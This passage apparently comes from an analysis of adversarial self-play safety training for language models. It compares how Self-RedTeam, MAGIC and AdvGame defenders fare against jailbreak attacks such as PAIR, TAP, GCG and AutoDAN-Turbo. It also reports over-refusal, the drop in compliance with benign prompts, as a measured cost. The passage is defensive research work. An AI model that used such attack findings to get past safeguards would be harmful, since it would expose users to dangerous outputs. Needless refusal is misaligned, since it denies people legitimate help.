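| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% → 19.8% | 36.3% → 5.5% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 100% → 94.4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the papers used different judges, which is probably why the untrained model's scores on WildJailbreak differ so much. MAGIC's figures come from Qwen3Guard, the judge that also supplied its training rewards, so they may partly reflect training to score well with that judge. The improvement was smaller with GPT-4o as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong automated attack, still succeeded on 54.7% of HarmBench requests against the MAGIC model, down from 75%.

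All three defenders became much safer without refusing many more benign prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, AdvGame cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4% but also cut compliance with the benchmark's benign prompts from 98.8% to 69.9%. The paper attributes the drop in compliance to a weaker attacker that covered fewer kinds of benign prompt.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from training the attacker. Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 37.2% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 50.5% for a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks. When the attacker in AdvGame learned only the correct output format, the defender's rate of harmful answers was 16.6% instead of 8.5%.

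MAGIC reports the opposite result. Its defender gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts after training against a frozen attacker, and to 19.8% after training against one that kept learning. Training the attacker did reduce needless refusals, raising compliance with benign XSTest prompts from 81.2% to 94.5%. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned to attack from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies, so it was probably a much stronger opponent than AdvGame's frozen one.

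Some of AdvGame's gains come mostly from weight averaging rather than from its payoffs. During training, it generates prompts and answers with a moving average of each network's recent weights. Without this averaging, the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. In this experiment, averaging reduced harmful answers more than training the attacker did.

### How far from equilibrium?

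None of these papers measured the distance from equilibrium. To estimate it, researchers would have to freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it, then freeze the final attacker and train a new defender.

Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training, and suggest that training was approaching the region their theorem describes. But this rate measures only how the defender did against the attacker it trained with. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 HarmBench requests, and interpret the increasingly stable results as an equilibrium. A new attacker might still have done better against these defenders than any attacker they tested.

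The benchmark results do allow a rough calculation, which is not in the papers. Take an approximate equilibrium of the game in the theorem of Liu and colleagues, where neither player can gain more than γ. The defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so the earlier bound for approximate equilibria gives

average score on every prompt ≥ −2γ

A pair within 0.05 of equilibrium would therefore average at least −0.1 on every prompt. If the defender always gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, its score on that prompt is −1, so γ must be at least 0.5.

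In the safety tests, Self-RedTeam's models always chose the most probable next word, so each prompt had one fixed answer. As the table shows, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 48.9% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts. With answers chosen this way, the model was at least 0.5 from equilibrium in the theorem's game, on a scale from −1 to 1, whichever attacker it was paired with. Its record in training was nearly perfect, perhaps because its own attacker had not found the prompts that still worked.

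AdvGame's experiments come closest to a search for profitable deviations, because they include attacks adapted to the final defender. Two of them, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to keep improving a readable prompt. A third, GCG, uses the defender's gradients to find strings of text that are often unreadable. These are the success rates on HarmBench requests, with ten attempts per request for AdvGame's own attacker:

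| Defender trained with AdvGame | Its own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

GCG was more than twice as successful as AdvGame's own attacker against both the Qwen and Llama defenders. But the attacker might not have gained by switching to GCG, because GCG's unreadable prompts would incur a large penalty for moving away from the reference model. TAP's prompts are readable, so it is a more informative comparison. TAP did slightly worse than the trained attacker against Qwen and slightly better against Llama, which suggests that the Llama attacker was not yet a best response. The comparison is approximate, because the attacks had different numbers of attempts and AdvGame's attacker was trained to maximise a different payoff from HarmBench success.
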